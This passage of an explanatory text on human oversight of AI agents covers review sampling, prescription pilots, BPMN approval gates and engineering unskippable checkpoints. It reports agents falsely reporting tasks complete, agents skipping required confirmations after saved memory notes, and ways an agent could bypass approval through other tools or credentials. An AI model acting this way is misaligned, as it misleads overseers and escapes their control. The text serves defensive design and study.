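These figures also assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 70% of errors, 100 cases with no detected errors are compatible with a true error rate of about 4%. If they catch 30%, the same record is compatible with a rate of about 10%. Adverse events in the first stage are even weaker evidence about the app, because two physicians have already had the chance to stop a bad prescription. The effect on patients of prescribing without a prior check can't be observed until the second stage.

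Once a system reaches the sampling stage, reviewers can take a long time to find new faults. Suppose the app wrote 200 prescriptions a month, and an update introduced an error in 2% of them. The monthly sample of 20 would have about a one in three chance of including any of the errors. The extra review of side effects would help with errors that patients notice. For the rest, a careful designer would restore the gate and restart the count after any substantial change to the model.

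An AI system's record on one kind of case may not carry over to another. Utah's earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, accounts for this by treating each class of drug separately. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class before the system can renew those drugs on its own, after which reviewers sample about 10% of renewals.

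Doctronic's pilot shows how slow the process can be. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that after about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a practitioner authorising every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the company had rated the harm in its reported disagreements with clinicians as minor to moderate at most. The office still considered it too early for firm conclusions.

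The Doctronic pilot also led to a dispute over who should judge the evidence. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately, objecting that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. The board wanted people with medical backgrounds to review such proposals before they start. It has a point, because a state office can count incidents, but deciding whether a disagreement over a prescription is minor takes clinical knowledge.

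### Fast agents and limits set in advance

Ratings, gates and samples work best when a single action can do noticeable harm, but some harm builds up from actions that would each get a low rating. Baum and colleagues argue for anticipatory oversight because of this problem, and their example is the agent that handles a research group head's correspondence.

Approving every action defeats the purpose of the agent, and reviewing totals comes too late. The user therefore has to decide what matters to her before the agent acts, in a form that changes what it does.

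Baum and colleagues support this with Sheridan's account of supervising automatic machinery, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. As automation increases, monitoring becomes harder and people's attention drifts. Most of the supervisor's useful work is then planning and teaching beforehand, and learning afterwards. A manager who delegates works in a similar way. But a new employee picks up unwritten standards from colleagues, and the manager can ask whether they have understood. An agent can't reliably pick up unwritten standards or tell her whether it has understood, so the group head has to write her standards down.

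The standards that matter here apply to more than single actions, so a series of reasonable actions can still violate them. A self-driving car can brake and merge correctly throughout a journey and still ignore the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. The agent may reasonably forward an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has asked for it, but after half a dozen such emails, the manuscript has spread further than the group head's duty of confidentiality allows. A reviewer who checked each email separately might well have approved them all. With a limit of two recipients per manuscript, the agent would have had to ask before sending it to a third.

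She is unlikely to think of that limit at the start, but she often notices a preference she had never put into words when she inspects the agent's work, and can then add it to her written agenda. For this to work, the agenda has to preserve her reasons and their exceptions, the record has to be readable, and her revisions have to take effect quickly. The record also can't consist of the agent's own reports. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

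The main weakness is that limits set in advance miss cases nobody foresaw. In one of Baum and colleagues' own examples, the agent has permission to decline unsolicited media requests, and then a long-standing collaborator writes to the group head as a journalist. Baum and colleagues accept that no fuller wording of the rule could have ruled out every such surprise. They propose revising the agenda after each one and including an escalation trigger for unfamiliar cases.

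The answer is only partly convincing. Revision helps the next person but comes too late for anyone the gap has already harmed. The trigger also works only if the agent, or the software around it, recognises an unfamiliar case. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and colleagues, who found that language models do well on tidy ethical examples but struggle to pick out the morally relevant details in noisy material. An inbox is full of such material, so the trigger may fail where it is most needed.

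Baum and colleagues also argue that the group head remains answerable for harm she could not have foreseen, because she could have taken precautions when she wrote the agenda. By "answerable" they mean that she owes the people affected an explanation, not that she necessarily deserves blame. This gives a neglected student someone to question, but it doesn't restore the missed supervision. Finding time to inspect and revise is also a heavy demand on the group head, and an organisation should count those hours in its capacity sum like any other review.

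Still, the argument holds for harm that accumulates from small actions. An orchestrator could alert the group head before the week is over that students are losing their meetings, but only if somebody had told it to count them, and that is a limit set in advance. The argument doesn't remove the need for gates, though. Baum and colleagues present the two as complements, and a designer can put gates on a few dangerous actions without requiring approval for every action. If an action can do serious, irreversible harm, even one unforeseen case is too many, so it should keep its gate even though the agent has to wait.

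## Drawing human decisions into a process model

The online shop has decided that a person must approve every refund above €450. The shop now has to move that rule from a planning table into the software that pays refunds, in a form that managers and auditors can also read. It can do this with a process model, a formal diagram or text that sets out the steps of a workflow, their order and who performs them. Software called a workflow engine can run the model, starting each step only when its conditions are met.

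Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) is the standard graphical language for process models. The Object Management Group (OMG), a computer industry standards consortium, maintains it. OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation* (2014) presents BPMN as a flowchart-like notation that business staff can use directly and that is precise enough to translate into software. The current version, 2.0.2, dates from January 2014, well before companies began putting language-model agents into their workflows.

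### The symbols

A simple diagram needs only seven elements:

| Element | Symbol | Meaning | In the refund process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Circle | Something that happens, such as a start, a deadline or an end | A refund request arrives |
| Task | Rounded rectangle | A unit of work | Check the order |
| Gateway | Diamond | A point where paths split or join | Is the refund above €450? |
| Sequence flow | Solid arrow | The order of the steps | From checking the order to the gateway |
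| Pool | Large box | One participant, such as a company | The shop, the customer |
| Lane | Strip inside a pool | A group of tasks, usually those of one person, role or system | The agent, the reviewer, the supervisor |
| Message flow | Dashed arrow | Communication between two pools | The customer's request to the shop |

A reader can follow a diagram by imagining a token that starts at the first event and moves along the solid arrows. OMG's *Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN)* (2011), the full specification of version 2.0, uses such a token to define how each element behaves. An exclusive gateway sends the token down one path, while a parallel gateway sends a token down every path, and another parallel gateway further on waits until all the tokens have arrived. In these terms, a gate is a task that holds the token until a person completes the task.

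Tokens never travel along message flows, and a "send task" is complete as soon as its message has been sent. The shop could easily make the mistake of drawing "Ask the supervisor for approval" as a send task and putting the payment next, in which case the payment wouldn't wait for the supervisor's answer.

### Drawing an approval

BPMN has no symbol for an approval. Fred Cummins of Agile Enterprise Design raised this with OMG in an issue titled *BPMN does not explicitly identify a model element for "approval"* (2007), arguing that approvals matter for control and regulatory compliance. OMG closed the issue without a change and deferred it to version 2.0. In that version, an approval is still an ordinary task with a suitable name, so an auditor has to read the task labels to find every approval in a process.

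A gate has to be a user task, whatever its label. The engine assigns a user task, marked with a human figure, to a person and tracks it until that person finishes. The engine doesn't track a manual task, marked with a hand, so a manual task can't hold up a payment.

The specification includes an approval in a purchasing process. After the quotations arrive, a regional manager performs the user task "Approve Order". At the gateway that follows, the "Approved" branch leads to the order and its shipment, and the "Not Approved" branch ends the process. The manager makes the decision in the task, and the gateway only routes the process accordingly. OMG's *BPMN 2.0 by Example* (2010) illustrates the same point with a clerk who chooses between normal post and a special carrier before the token reaches the gateway.

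After the shipment, someone performs a second user task, "Review Order". Both tasks have the same symbol, but only the person performing the first can stop an order.

The diagram also doesn't show who may approve. That information is in the file behind it, which in OMG's example assigns the task to a regional manager based on the country in the order's address. Two diagrams can look identical even if one file requires a manager's approval and the other lets buyers approve their own orders, so an auditor needs the file as well as the diagram.

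The shop's version could run as follows:

1. The agent checks the order and proposes a refund.
2. A gateway sends amounts up to €450 to payment and larger ones to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer performs the user task "Decide on refund" and records a decision with a reason.
4. A second gateway sends approved refunds to payment. For rejected ones, the agent sends the customer the reason and explains how to ask for another look.

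### When nobody answers

As drawn, the third step can wait forever. BPMN lets the designer attach a timer to the border of a task. A timer with a solid outline cancels the task when it goes off and sends the token down a different path. One with a dashed outline leaves the task open and starts an additional path beside it. If the shop sets a timer for four hours, the outline and the destination together determine what happens to an unanswered request:

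| Outline | Where the timer's path leads | Result after four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Dashed | An alert to the supervisor | The refund still waits for the reviewer |
| Solid | A decision task for the supervisor | The refund waits for the supervisor instead |
| Solid | A refusal | The customer gets no refund, and nobody has considered the case |
| Solid | Payment | The refund goes out unchecked |
| Dashed | Payment | The refund goes out, and the reviewer's task stays open |

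The first two arrangements keep the gate. The fourth turns the user task into a veto window, although the reviewer's box looks unchanged. The fifth is a mistake because the timer creates a second token, so a reviewer who approves the refund an hour later triggers a second payment.

BPMN also has an escalation event, which passes a problem from a sub-process to the larger process that contains it. In OMG's example, a purchasing team waits for a delivery. If it takes more than two days, the event prompts the larger process to tell the customer about the delay, and the team keeps waiting. By default an escalation event doesn't cancel anything, so a designer who wants to take a decision away from an unresponsive reviewer has to choose the interrupting form.

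### What BPMN lacks for agents

Standard BPMN can express a human decision reasonably well, but *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2024) found that BPMN is much less able to represent the agents around that decision. A designer can draw an agent as a lane or a pool, but nothing marks it as an agent, and only a written note can warn that its output is uncertain. BPMN also has no element for an agent that checks its own answer, or for several agents that settle on a shared answer. The designer has to build these from loops and gateways and explain the rest in notes, which readers may interpret differently and process engines can't execute.

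Ait and colleagues extended the notation in three main ways:

- **Agent lanes** carry a role, manager or worker, and a trust score from 0 to 100 for the reliability of the agent's output. A manager selects the valid answer when agents cooperate by role or debate.
- **Agent tasks** can specify how the agent refines its answer. In self-reflection it criticises its own work, in cross-reflection other agents do so, and in human reflection a person does. A task can have its own trust score too.
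- **Agent gateways** come in pairs. The opening gateway states how agents work together, which can be by voting, by role, by debate or in competition. The closing gateway states whose answer wins, for example the majority's, the leader's or the fastest agent's.

If the agents are in separate pools, message flows carry the same information as the gateways. Small letters identify each choice, so "h" on a task means human reflection and "r-l" on a closing gateway means a leader decides.

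Ait and colleagues illustrate the extension with a bug report in a software project. A user reports the bug. An agent called AgentReviewer checks that the report is valid and then double-checks its own assessment. If the bug is real, two coding agents independently write a fix. AgentReviewer picks one, taking account of how uncertain each coding agent is if their answers differ. A human maintainer then reviews the chosen fix. The process has five lanes in both notations:

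| Part of the process | Standard BPMN | Extended notation |
|---|---|---|
| The three agents | Ordinary lanes that only their names distinguish from the humans' | Agent lanes, each with a role and a trust score |
| AgentReviewer double-checks the report | An extra looping task, "Provide feedback on answer", with its stopping condition in plain language | One agent task marked "s" for self-reflection |
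| Two agents write fixes | A box around their tasks with the label "cooperation" | An opening gateway marked "r" for cooperation by role |
| AgentReviewer picks one | A complex gateway with a note that AgentReviewer decides | A closing gateway marked "r-l" |
| The maintainer reviews the fix | An ordinary task | An ordinary task |

The extended diagram is shorter and turns several notes into properties that software could read. But the last row is the same in both columns. The extension helps a reader see what has happened to a fix before it reaches the maintainer, but adds nothing to the maintainer's own decision. Human reflection doesn't fill that gap, because it means giving an agent feedback to improve its answer, not having the power to stop it.

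### Follow-up work

Ait and colleagues built an open-source editor for the extended notation, but left its evaluation and the generation of running code for later. Work since then has added features faster than it has tested them. Eger, Rose and Dinter's *BPMN4CAI* (2026) extends BPMN for chatbots. Its human escalation event records why the chatbot is handing over, to whom, and what that person needs to know about the conversation so far. An ordinary BPMN escalation doesn't require this information. *BPMN4CAI* also adds an AI decision gateway with a threshold, so the decision is made in the gateway itself. This goes against OMG's advice that a gateway should only route, and makes it harder to see who or what decided. The paper demonstrates the notation on one modelled case, a chatbot that gives insurance advice.

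Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Towards Automated Governance*, which uses a text language instead of diagrams to write rules about who decides. Only 24% of the 25 highly popular open-source projects they examined stated who accepts code and how. The language can specify a vote, a consensus or a leader's decision, with a deadline, and a decision engine applies the result on the code-hosting site GitHub.

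Their sample policy shows how easily a rule can leave out human approval. Maintainers have ten days to vote on a change, and 40% in favour is enough. Two of the three maintainers are human and one is an agent, but the policy excludes one of the humans. If the remaining two votes count equally, the agent's vote is half the total, which is enough to pass the change even if the human votes against it. The sample only illustrates the syntax, and the language lets a designer combine policies so that a separate vote by humans must also pass, but someone has to notice that this is necessary.

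These papers don't test whether people understand the notations better than standard BPMN, or whether reviewers who work within such models catch more errors.

### From a diagram to a running workflow

*From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs the diagram. SemTalk, a modelling tool, translates a BPMN model into a workflow for LangGraph, a framework for building agent applications as graphs of connected steps. Three of the four authors work for Semtation, which makes SemTalk.

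Their mapping covers these elements:

| BPMN element | In the running workflow | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Data object or property | Shared state | Steps read and write the workflow's variables here |
| Service or script task | Fixed step | Software follows set logic, without a language model |
| Agentic task | Step with a language model | The agent reasons and calls tools in a loop until it finishes |
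| User task | Dialog | A person reads the case and responds |
| Sequence flow | Connection between steps | Work moves to the next step |
| Exclusive gateway | Routing function | A fixed expression selects one path from the shared state |
| Parallel gateway | Branches that split and rejoin | The workflow waits at the join for every branch |
| Agentic participant or pool | Separate workflow with a tool interface | Other agents can call it as they would any tool |

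The process model controls when a step runs and leaves the agent to decide how to do the work in it. In the shop, the process model would start "Propose refund" when a request arrives and pass the result to the reviewer. In that step, the agent would choose which records to read and how to explain its proposal. The designer gives the agent a prompt, a language model and a list of tools, and the agent can draw on process models and knowledge graphs for context about the organisation.

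The workflow can pause for people in two ways. A user task can open a dialog, such as a small form in a chat program, and LangGraph's interrupts can halt the workflow at chosen points. Fillies and colleagues write that interrupts "can support" human interaction, which leaves open whether every user task triggers one. Their mapping has no entry for timers or escalation events, so the shop might have to program its four-hour limit separately.

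The work shows that such a translation is feasible, but Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't evaluated it systematically or formally validated that the running workflow keeps the diagram's meaning. They list human interaction among the features that still need checking, so a builder should at least reject a test refund and confirm that no money moves. Fillies and colleagues also accept that a diagram can't guarantee that an agent chooses the right tool or produces a correct result. SemTalk doesn't yet represent trust, uncertainty or reflection as Ait and colleagues proposed.

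### Errors to look for in a model

Letting an agent decide how to do a task is safe only if nothing consequential happens inside that task. Suppose the shop draws one agentic task, "Handle refund request", gives the agent the payment tool, and puts the reviewer's task next. The engine waits for the agent to finish before passing the token to the reviewer, and by then the money may have gone, although the diagram appears to have a human check. The signs of this problem are a vague verb such as "handle" in the task's label and, in its properties, a tool that can pay, send or delete. The designer should split the task so that the agent proposes a refund using read-only tools, the reviewer decides, and a service task pays any approved refund.

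Agentic participants can make this error harder to find. A tool that looks like a single action may start a process with its own agents and payments, and an agent can call it without information about that process. An auditor therefore has to inspect every process that an agent can call. If the designer can't fix the order of an agent's steps in advance, they can still list the permitted activities without ordering them in BPMN's ad-hoc sub-process, a box marked with a tilde. The payment can stay outside the box, behind the gate. OMG cautions that engines have difficulty monitoring such sub-processes.

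A running system can also depart from a correct diagram. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) points out that a language model that reads a BPMN description and makes its own plan works outside the engine, so nothing guarantees that it follows the diagram. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) says that getting agents to execute BPMN workflows reliably is an open challenge.

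In Fournier and Limonad's alternative, the engine still controls the process. It pauses at set points, requests a recommendation from an agent, applies it and continues. At the highest of their three levels of autonomy, however, the agent can recommend skipping or removing a task, which could be an approval. The designer specifies which kinds of intervention each process permits, and should forbid these two in any process with a gate.

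This error is hard to see in the model alone. One warning sign is a manual task, or a task with no type, just before a consequential action. Another is a pool that no engine runs. Such a pool can be sensible, as in OMG's example of a software company's support desk, where a ticket system assigns the cases but a support agent walks over to ask a developer for advice. It is a poor choice for an approval that has to stop a payment. To find out whether the system follows the model, someone has to compare the execution logs with the arrows in the model.

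Trust scores cause a different problem, because a process model can show a score on a lane with no record of the test behind it. Ait and colleagues suggest that a score "could be derived" from the language model or the agent's setup, but give no method. A score without that record does the most damage when a gateway uses it to route work. If the agent's lane has a fixed score of 80, and a gateway sends work to a person only when trust is below 70, no case ever reaches the person, while a score of 65 would send them every case. Ait and colleagues plan to combine an agent's general score with its confidence in each result, which would let the route vary from case to case.

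A single score per agent is probably too coarse. In *A-SAW* (2026), a study of an agent that drafts software architecture documents, several of the 13 participants trusted the agent more for some work than for other work. One gave it 90 for the most general diagrams and 60 or 70 for the most detailed. These scores are impressions rather than measured error rates, but the shop could measure its own error rates by sampling, and attach to each task the error rate, the number of cases checked and the date. One participant also observed that people sometimes try to avoid reviewing a document because it looks professional, and a high score beside the document may well make that worse.

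The last error is an approval with no way to refuse. In the simplest case, a user task has only one outgoing arrow, so the reviewer can only approve or leave the task undone. If the task has a timer that leads to payment, leaving it undone also pays the refund. A less obvious case involves the default path, marked with a small slash, which the token takes when no other condition is true. If payment is the default and only the exact answer "rejected" leads elsewhere, a blank or misspelt answer pays the refund. Payment should require an explicit approval, and refusal should be the default.

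The process model should also specify what happens after a refusal. If a refused case returns to the agent for revision, the agent could resubmit it until a tired reviewer gives in, so the designer should limit the number of attempts and then send the case to a supervisor. Ait and colleagues give a bug-report example in which the maintainer reviews the final proposal and resolves the bug, but they don't explain what happens if the maintainer refuses the fix. Anyone adapting the example would have to decide whether to send a refused fix to the coding agents, AgentReviewer or a human programmer.

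## Making a checkpoint impossible to skip

The online shop's process model now holds every refund above €450 until a reviewer decides. The hold works only if the agent has no other way to reach the payment system and the software resumes each paused refund correctly. The shop therefore has to decide where to put the "ask a person first" rule, and then make the pause reliable.

### Where to put the rule

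There are four common places:

| Place | What holds the payment back | How the payment could still go out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The language model follows the rule | The model forgets, misreads or reinterprets the rule |
| The application's code | A condition sits in front of the payment call | The agent uses a tool or route that has no such condition |
| The workflow engine | The payment step starts only after the reviewer's task ends | The agent's own account can also make payments |
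| A separate oversight service | The service decides whether a person must approve, and returns the answer | The agent never calls the service, or ignores the answer |

An agent's instructions are the weakest place to put a checkpoint. Peng and Wu point out in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) that telling an agent to wait for approval does not block the payment itself.

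An agent can also stop asking for confirmation on important tasks because a user told it to stop on minor ones. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents small coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent saved a note about this in its memory. The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company's payments go. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the required check in under 1% of episodes. With one, Sonnet skipped it in 66–81% and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the kind of task.

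In these scenarios, the agent had to work out from its surroundings why it should ask for confirmation, so an explicit rule in its instructions might work better. But the users had waived confirmation only for chores. Reading the agents' notes is not a dependable safeguard either, because how broad a note was did not consistently predict what the agent would do.

A check in the application's code works even if the model forgets the rule, but it protects only the code path that contains it. If the shop checks the amount only in its refund function, an agent that can also issue store credit can give away €500 without triggering the check. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) ranks such code above instructions but below checks in the tool itself, since an agent can't get around a payment tool that blocks the payment. Controls outside the agent's process, such as a gateway or an account permission, rank highest.

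The ranking also suggests that the shop should give the payment credentials only to the workflow engine's payment step. If the agent's account can make payments, the agent can skip the engine's approval step.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a strict version of this arrangement. The language model can only propose an action from a fixed list, and an ordinary program with no language model allows or denies the proposal. If that program is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can get a denied action carried out. The guarantee covers only authorisation, so the model can still propose a bad refund and a reviewer can still approve it.

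### Pausing and resuming

A reviewer may take hours to answer, so the software can't just keep running until then. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the agent framework LangGraph handles this. It saves the state of the work, pauses, lets a person review, and resumes from the saved state with the person's answer added. A payment needs two more precautions, which makes five steps:

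1. Save the state of the work.
2. Send the reviewer the request.
3. Wait for an answer or a time limit.
4. Check that the facts behind the request still hold.
5. Resume once only.

The saved state must include everything the workflow needs to continue. Programmers also call this saved copy a "checkpoint", but it involves no human decision. In an example from *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026), an agent drafts answers to policy questions, and the software saves the draft, its risk level and the relevant passages. Without durable storage, a high-risk case can't finish after the pause. If the work never returns to the workflow after approval, an ordinary ticket queue is usually simpler.

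*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five widely used agent frameworks save and resume work. Three of them can hold a run while a person decides, and in all three the pending approval survived a crash. But when a crash interrupted the work itself, LangGraph and CrewAI repeated steps they had already completed. After one such crash, CrewAI's saved state looked correct even though a step had run twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice and the workflow's own records would have shown nothing wrong.

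The approval request should state the exact action, including the amount and recipient of any payment. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a design in which the software shows the approver this content and later checks the execution against it, so an agent can't get approval for one payment and make another.

A gate needs a rule for what happens when no one responds, like the timers in a BPMN model. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives each pause a saved state, a condition for release, an optional time limit and a token for resuming. Execution also resumes when the time runs out, so to keep an action from going ahead without approval, the designer has to make an unanswered request count as a refusal or pass it to another reviewer.

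An approval can also be out of date, even when the reviewer made no mistake. In Peng and Wu's example, a team has a daily limit of ten credits and has spent nine. An agent asks to transfer one more, and the request goes to a person. While the person is deciding, another agent spends the last credit. If the software then makes the first transfer because it was approved, the team will have spent 11 credits. To prevent this, the software can check the budget again before it resumes, or reserve the credit while the request waits. Reserving the credit ensures that it is still available if the person approves the transfer, but other work can't use it in the meantime. If the software only checks again, the person may spend time reviewing a transfer that can no longer go ahead.

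The second check has to cover the facts the approval depends on. If someone approves an invoice payment just before a colleague blocks the supplier, the design from *Beyond Approved Actions* cancels the approval. In an experiment in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one session read a file and asked for approval to change it, but another session saved a newer version before the approval took effect. The software checked again who was asking, which file they wanted and whether the permission was current, but not the file's version, so it overwrote the newer work. The experiment was a single run, which is enough to show that the failure can happen. To prevent it, the software has to compare versions and write the file in one indivisible operation, so that no other change can happen between the two steps.

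The software must also ensure that each approval triggers its action only once. When Khan had 16 processes answer the same waiting approval in LangGraph at the same moment, the approved action ran 16 times, in all ten trials on each of two databases. LangGraph doesn't durably record an approval as used until the approved step has finished. If that step waits ten seconds for a bank, any duplicate approval that arrives during that time runs the step again.

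Khan fixed this with an optional add-on that makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before it does anything else. Only one claim succeeds, and the other processes are refused before the step runs. Khan triggered the collisions deliberately, so the tests don't show how often they happen in practice, but a double click or an automatic retry could cause one.

A related fault can occur when a reviewer changes their mind. When Khan approved a request in LangGraph and then sent a rejection to the same saved point, the software ignored the rejection and repeated the outcome of the approval. In a version of this test with live language models, the fault appeared in all 80 runs. A reviewer who clicks "reject" after "approve" might reasonably believe they have withdrawn the payment.

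*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns that a timeout can leave the outcome of even a single attempt unknown. The bank may have paid the refund but its reply may have got lost, so if the shop tries again, it may pay twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique reference that the shop sends with the payment so that the bank recognises a repeat.

### A language for required steps

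The workflow engine can hold a payment until a task ends, but BPMN has no standard way to give the payment tool proof that somebody checked the work. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) presents a language that supplies such proof. The language is designed for software development, where agents write code and people decide what goes into the product. A team describes its process in a file, called a protocol, and an engine will not load the file if it breaks certain rules.

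| Part of a protocol | How it works | In the standard example |
|---|---|---|
| Modes | Each stage of work has its own tools, and no tool belongs to two modes | The producer mode can edit and test code, and only the reviewer mode can approve and merge it |
| Validators | Each checks the work against set criteria, before or after a task runs, and returns a pass, a warning or a blocker | A security validator reads the task description beforehand, and a quality validator examines the result |
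| Agreement rule | It sets how many validators must pass the work: one, a majority, a chosen number or all | A chosen number |
| Token | It permits one task, works once, expires, and carries a signature that agents cannot produce | The engine starts no coding task without one |
| Blocker | It stops the work whatever the other validators decide | A password in the code could trigger one |

When an agent tries to start a task, the engine runs the validators for that stage. If none returns a blocker and enough of them pass the work, the engine issues a token and the task starts. If too few pass it, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to repair the problem, and the validators check each attempt. When the attempts run out, the remaining warning becomes a blocker.

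No agent can override a blocker. The engine halts, reports which validators objected and why, and waits for a person, whose decision begins a new run. A pause invalidates tokens, so the validators must check the work again when it resumes. This guards against the stale approvals Peng and Wu describe.

Many validators are language models, so most of the checking in this scheme is not human oversight. People step in at two points, to resolve blockers and to move work from one mode to the next. The engine runs only one mode at a time and can't switch modes by itself. Finished code passes between modes as plain data with no permissions attached. The standard protocol puts a different person in control of each mode. A small team may give both jobs to the same person, but then nobody independent reviews the work, even though the tools remain separate.

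The shop could borrow this structure. In a proposing mode, the agent would have tools that can read orders but not make payments. In a paying mode, the payment tool would accept only a refund with a valid token. The reviewer would move the proposal from the proposing mode to the paying mode.

Prifti and colleagues prove that validation always comes before execution in any protocol that gives each mode separate tools, each role a unique name and each task at least one validator. In every run of such a protocol, agents also use only their current mode's tools, no token exists for work with a blocker, and the log records every operation. The result still holds when tasks create subtasks, to any depth. Lean, a program for checking proofs, has confirmed the core of the argument for a single run.

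The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- **Only validators can sign.** An agent that got hold of the signing key could write its own permission.
- **Agents can reach only the tools of their current mode.** A payment password left in a settings file would break this.
- **Everything goes through the engine.** This includes each person's change of mode, and the engine logs it all.

An attacker or a careless administrator would bypass the checkpoint by breaking one of these assumptions, so a tester should spend more time on them than on the proof. The theorem also guarantees only that validators run, whatever their quality. Prifti and colleagues' own experiment includes a validator that passes everything, added because the language requires a check before each task. The theorem would also hold if a person cleared every blocker without reading it.

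### How many errors get through

Prifti and colleagues also model how much the checks help. Suppose a piece of work has five stages, and the agent has a 10% chance of introducing a defect at each one. Without independent checks, the chance that at least one defect gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Now add three validators to each stage, each of which misses 20% of defects. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same defect only 0.8% of the time. But validators built on similar language models tend to have the same blind spots. The model therefore supposes that in a fraction ρ of checks, the validators either all catch the defect or all miss it. In the rest, they err independently. If each validator misses a defect with probability p, the chance that all K of them miss it is

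ρp + (1 − ρ)p^K

With p = 0.2, K = 3 and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.008, or about 6.6%.

When the validators catch a defect, the agent tries to repair it. Suppose 10% of repairs fail. The runs with failed repairs then stop and wait for a person.

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| A defect gets through unnoticed | 5 × 0.1 × 0.066 | At most 3.3% |
| The run stops for a person | 5 × 0.1 × 0.934 × 0.1 | Up to 4.7% |

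The shares are upper limits because the sums count a run twice if two of its stages fail. In 1,000 runs, silent failures fall from about 410 to at most 33, with up to 47 interruptions.

By the same formula, adding two more validators of the same kind would lower the miss rate only from 6.6% to 6.0%, because the shared blind spots remain. Halving ρ would lower it to 3.7%. A fixed test, or a person who looks at the work differently, would therefore probably help more than another language model with the same training. The 6.6% figure assumes that all three validators must pass the work. If two passes were enough, and the third validator gave only a warning, the miss rate would double to about 13%.

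These inputs are illustrative, and the 41% makes the comparison look better than it should because it assumes that an agent working from instructions alone catches none of its own defects, when it would surely catch some. The 4.7% also leaves out false alarms. In a simulation with three validators no more accurate than a coin toss, requiring all three to pass blocked 88% of good tasks. Under that rule, one faulty validator that always returns a blocker would stop every task.

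The model only covers a run until it stops, and the reviewer still has to make the right decision after that. If reviewers catch 70% of the defects that reach them, as the shop assumed in its break-even rule, up to another 1.4% of runs end with a defect that a reviewer approved.

### What the bug-fixing experiment tested

Prifti and colleagues tried the process on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, with hidden tests that check whether each fix works. The method they chose was to make the smallest change that fixes the reported failure and leave unrelated files alone. They gave the same coding agent the bug report alone, the report with the method as written instructions, or the report within a process that enforced the method. In that process, a validator inspected each finished fix and sent it back, up to four times, if it changed too much.

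| Coding model and sample | Tasks | Report alone | Written instructions | Enforced process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, first sample | 94 | 59.6% | 55.3% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, second sample | 96 | 49.0% | 53.1% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, first sample | 98 | 50.0% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, third sample | 191 | 50.3% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss 20B, a weaker model | 99 | 9.1% | 19.2% | 14.1% |

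With the two DeepSeek models, the written instructions made no significant difference in any sample. Prifti and colleagues put the gain from the enforced process at 14 to 22 points. The gain over written instructions was about 14 to 20 points and was significant in all four samples. The gain over the report alone ranged from 9.5 to 22 points, and the smallest gain was not significant.

The weaker model did not gain significantly from the process, although the written instructions helped it. It used up all four repair attempts in 47 of its 99 tasks. The failure model predicts this, since an agent that can't fix a bug at first usually can't fix it after criticism either.

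The experiment tests an enforced process, not human judgement, because no person reviewed the work. The engine ran in an advisory mode that sent faulty work back for repair but never blocked it permanently. On the sample of 191 tasks, the researchers also ran the same check-and-retry loop as a plain script, with no engine and no tokens. The script solved 59.7% of tasks, against 60.7% for the full engine and 49.7% for the report alone. They rescored every version for this comparison, and the full engine's gain was 11 points instead of 17. The improvement came from checking and retrying, and enforcement added little. Enforcement would matter if an agent tried to skip the check, but the experiment didn't provoke that.

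A benchmark of this kind can't measure the value of a human gate because it scores each task as solved or unsolved. A run that stops to ask a person scores zero, the same as a wrong fix, although most teams would much prefer the question to the bug. If the agent would have solved any of the stopped tasks, the gate lowers the score. A different benchmark could score a stop above a wrong answer, but testing whether people then decide well would require real reviewers. Prifti and colleagues accept that this needs evidence from working deployments.

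### A separate oversight service

An organisation with many agents may not want to build the approval rule into each workflow. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes one shared service that handles all requests for human input. The paper compares this with how business software moved data into databases in the 1970s and workflows into their own engines in the 1980s.

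The service answers four questions about each request:

| Question | What the service settles | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| When? | The conditions for involving a person, such as risk, low confidence or a legal requirement | The refund exceeds €450, or the case is unfamiliar |
| Who? | The responsible role, and who holds it at that moment | The reviewer on duty |
| What kind of input? | Approval, a correction, more information or observation only | Approval or refusal, with a reason |
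| Which channel? | An application, a chat message, an email or a dashboard | Chat for urgent refunds, a dashboard for the rest |

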